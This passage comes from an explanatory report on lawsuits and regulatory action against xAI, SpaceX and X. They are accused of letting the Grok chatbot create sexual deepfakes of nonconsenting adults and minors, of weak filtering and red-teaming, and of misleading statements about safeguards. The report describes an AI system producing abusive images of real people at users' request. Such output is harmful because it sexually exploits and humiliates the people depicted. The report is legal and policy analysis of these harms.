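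Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, which is a formal demand to stop but not a court order. He demanded that xAI stop *creating* or publishing sexually explicit digital material of people who had not consented or who were minors. He separately demanded that it stop *facilitating* such material, or aiding and abetting it. He therefore treated xAI both as the maker of the pictures and as an accomplice of the users who make them. The second demand would still apply if a judge agreed with xAI that the user is the real creator.

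The California Attorney General's release lists as legal grounds the state's civil law on sexually explicit deepfakes, its criminal laws on child sexual abuse material and on sharing intimate images, and its Unfair Competition Law. The last forbids unlawful business practices in general, so the state can base a civil case on a breach of another law. These grounds are more definite than those of the 35 attorneys general, who wrote only that Grok's output "may violate" the law.

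However, Bonta's demand covered fewer pictures than the coalition's did a week later. His term, "sexually explicit", does not naturally describe a picture of an adult in an opaque bikini, which the coalition expressly included. xAI could have satisfied much of his letter while still allowing the most common edit in January.

It is unclear whether xAI answered within the five days. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) described those two states' cases as the first by any US state, so California had not sued over the images by 23 November, and neither had Arizona, where Attorney General Kris Mayes also opened an investigation in January. Ten months without a lawsuit is not unusual for an investigation of this size and does not mean that either state was satisfied.

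### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

Attorneys General Jay Jones of Virginia and Dan Rayfield of Oregon, both Democrats, sued on the same day in their own states' courts. The defendants include SpaceX, X Corp. and the renamed xAI. The two states coordinated the cases and both hired the law firm of Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. Stanciuc reported that SpaceX had expected at least one of the suits and had told investors in an October filing that Virginia was considering action.

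All the states' claims about the companies' knowledge and motives are so far allegations. According to AsiaOne, both complaints rely heavily on journalists' investigations, so they should not count as independent confirmation of the journalists' findings.

#### Safeguards

Oregon alleges that Grok lacked protections that are standard in the industry. Silverman lists them:

- adequate *red-teaming* before release, in which testers try to make a system misbehave
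- adequate filtering of requests and finished pictures
- evaluation by independent outsiders
- effective monitoring of the tricks people use to get past restrictions

The parties are likely to dispute the word "adequate." xAI told the Canadian regulator that it was already screening both requests and pictures before the surge, and in November it said that its classifiers "screen every prompt" and check every output. If so, Oregon cannot show that Grok had no filters and would have to show that they were too weak. The plain requests that Grok fulfilled in January make that fairly easy. xAI's claim to screen everything may even hurt its case, because a filter that checked every finished picture and still passed thousands of images of undressed strangers was either badly built or set to permit them.

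Virginia cites more specific evidence from xAI's own publications. A *system prompt* is the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. According to Virginia, xAI used Grok's system prompt to instruct it to "assume good intent" and to state that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean a person is underage, while placing few restrictions on sexual content.

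This could be innocent, since adults often call one another girls and a chatbot that refused every sentence containing the word would be irritating. But xAI was also selling sexual imagery, where mistaking a child for an adult is the worst error the system can make. A cautious developer would have told the model to refuse any sexual request containing the word "teenage". It also matters whether the image generator followed those instructions or only the text chatbot did, which xAI's internal records should show.

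#### What the companies knew

Oregon also relies on reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It says xAI has filed more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation since 2025, fewer than 13,500 of which initially contained enough information for investigators to act on. Reports from xAI and X together rose 88%, from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January.

The monthly figures are weaker evidence than they seem because they include material that people uploaded to X without using Grok. The two months total about 337,000 reports, far more than Oregon attributes to xAI alone over a longer period, so X's ordinary traffic probably accounts for much of the total. Reports also increase when a company searches harder, and X says it ran extra sweeps in January.

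The 135,000 reports show that xAI knew people were trying to misuse its products. Federal law requires those reports, so xAI could not lawfully have withheld this evidence, which weakens any complaint that the state is punishing it for reporting. The missing information hurts xAI's case more, because the police need it to identify the users whom xAI calls the offenders.

#### Marketing

Both states say weak safeguards were a selling point. Virginia notes that xAI promoted Grok from the beginning as willing to "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". According to Dupré, Virginia alleges that the company saw "a market opportunity for more profits" in letting users make nonconsensual explicit images.

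xAI's public advertising proves that the company wanted customers who disliked refusals. To prove the alleged motive, that xAI wanted the abuse itself, Virginia would need internal messages or testimony.

The accounts of spicy mode also differ. According to Stanciuc, the states allege that it turns existing photographs of people into sexual pictures or videos. According to Silverman, Oregon alleges in its complaint that the mode turned *AI-generated* images into sexual clips. The difference matters because xAI did not offer the mode for uploaded photographs when the mode launched, though that could have changed later.

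#### The January restrictions

Virginia calls X's January statements about the changes "false, deceptive or misleading" because people could still make the images in the standalone app and on the website. It says the subscriber limit did not stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable". Oregon also cites later tests in which Grok still produced sexualized images.

X can reply that its announcement was literally true. X promised that the @Grok account would not edit real people into revealing clothing, and by then the account largely did not. But whether a statement is legally deceptive usually depends on the overall impression it leaves on an ordinary reader, and few such readers would have guessed that the same company's app was exempt.

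This defence is hard to reconcile with xAI's claim to the Canadian regulator that the measures had covered every version of Grok since 14 January. Either the claim is true and the Reuters test shows that the safeguard was failing badly, or xAI misinformed a regulator. Virginia and Oregon can press the company in either case.

Virginia's remark about profit fits the later paywall on Grok Imagine better than it fits the @Grok account.

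Oregon also argues that X's "zero tolerance" policy on child sexual exploitation is misleading, which seems harder to prove. Most people would understand the phrase as a promise to punish offenders, and a company can have such a policy without catching everyone. The claim would be stronger if Oregon showed that X left reported images of children online.

### What the states want from the courts

Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection act, and an order to stop the violations. The total depends almost entirely on what counts as one violation. The companies would owe $25,000, a negligible sum for SpaceX, if the court counted ten misleading announcements, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled consumers. In *Recent Press Releases* (2026), Virginia Attorney General Jones's office presents the suit as justice for "the millions of Virginians" with X accounts,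 which suggests that the state will argue for the larger count.

Silverman reports that Oregon puts its claim at more than $1 million and will specify the penalties at trial. The state is also seeking a jury trial, a permanent injunction, its legal costs, and an order making the companies give up unlawful profits. To show how widely an image could spread, Oregon cites SpaceX filings, according to which X and Grok have about 550 million monthly users combined, about 117 million of whom use Grok's AI features.

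According to a summary by the North Carolina Department of Justice, the attorneys general asked in January for changes to Grok and X and for action against abusive users, but not for money. Penalties would not directly achieve either, though a large enough penalty would make a weak filter more expensive than a strong one.

The injunctions could come closer to what the attorneys general asked for in their letter, and Oregon's legal theory seems better suited to that than a claim of deception alone. Besides misrepresentation, Oregon accuses the companies of failing to disclose known risks and of "unconscionable" practices, meaning conduct too unfair for the law to tolerate. A judge who found the practices unconscionable could order changes to Grok itself as well as to X's statements about it. It would be harder to use a claim of deception or unconscionability to make the companies delete the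 old pictures or give users control of their photographs, since the states are suing mainly over safety promises and missing safeguards. A settlement could include both measures, because the parties can agree to terms that a judge might not have ordered.

### The company's reply

xAI answered both suits in the statement of 23 November, which it posted on X. It called protecting children "non-negotiable" and said that sexual content involving minors, real or generated, is "abhorrent". It blamed people who had deliberately broken its terms of service, and said that it had "acted promptly" to tighten its protections against them.

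The statement is mostly right about who commits crimes against children, but it leaves much of the lawsuits unanswered. The states say the companies misled the public about Grok's safeguards, and the statement does not defend the January announcement that Virginia calls deceptive. It also does not mention the bikini edits.

The claim to have acted promptly is doubtful, because eleven days passed before the first technical limits. Eleven days would be quick for rebuilding an AI model, but slow for switching off one account's image generation.

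### Private and city lawsuits

Victims began suing before the states did. Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York on 15 January. On 23 January, the date of the attorneys general's letter, an unnamed woman filed a federal class action in California on behalf of herself and many others in the same position. In her *Class Action Complaint* (2026), she blames the chatbot, not its users, and describes Grok as a product that "humiliates and sexually exploits women and girls".

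Three Tennessee teenagers, two of them still minors, filed their own *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in the same federal court on 16 March. *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) reports their allegation that someone made nude and explicit images of them with a separate app powered by xAI's model, rather than on X. If that is right, xAI may not have known who the end user was and could not have just suspended him. It could still have filtered the pictures or chosen its business customers more carefully, so the case concerns what a developer owes to people harmed through somebody else's app.

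The teenagers' suit now has more plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI, another maker of image generators, according to Citizen Digital's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images*. Michigan Public (2026) reported that one of the new plaintiffs is a Wyoming woman in her twenties whose stepfather allegedly used Grok to generate about 7,000 sexually explicit images. The plaintiffs want money and better guardrails, and they accuse the company of failing to report suspected abuse properly.

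Citizen Digital reports on another class action, brought by a victim of child abuse. Her complaint contrasts Grok with the products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which largely block sexual image requests. Plaintiffs normally use such comparisons to show that a safer design was available.

Baltimore was the first of these plaintiffs to try the states' approach, eight months before they did. In a March complaint, the City of Baltimore (2026) accused X, xAI and SpaceX of violating its consumer protection ordinance and asked for civil penalties and an injunction. The city argues that xAI promoted Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Because a Maryland court would be applying a city ordinance, Virginia and Oregon could cite its ruling only as an example.

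It is not clear whether any of these cases has yet produced a ruling on who is liable. The plaintiffs in one federal suit, before Judge P. Casey Pitts, include a South Carolina woman who posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had altered it and published the result. KQED reported that xAI asked Judge Pitts to pause the suit while related federal criminal proceedings continue. Courts often grant such pauses because a person facing charges may refuse to testify in a civil case. A pause would delay any decision on whether xAI owes the plaintiffs anything.
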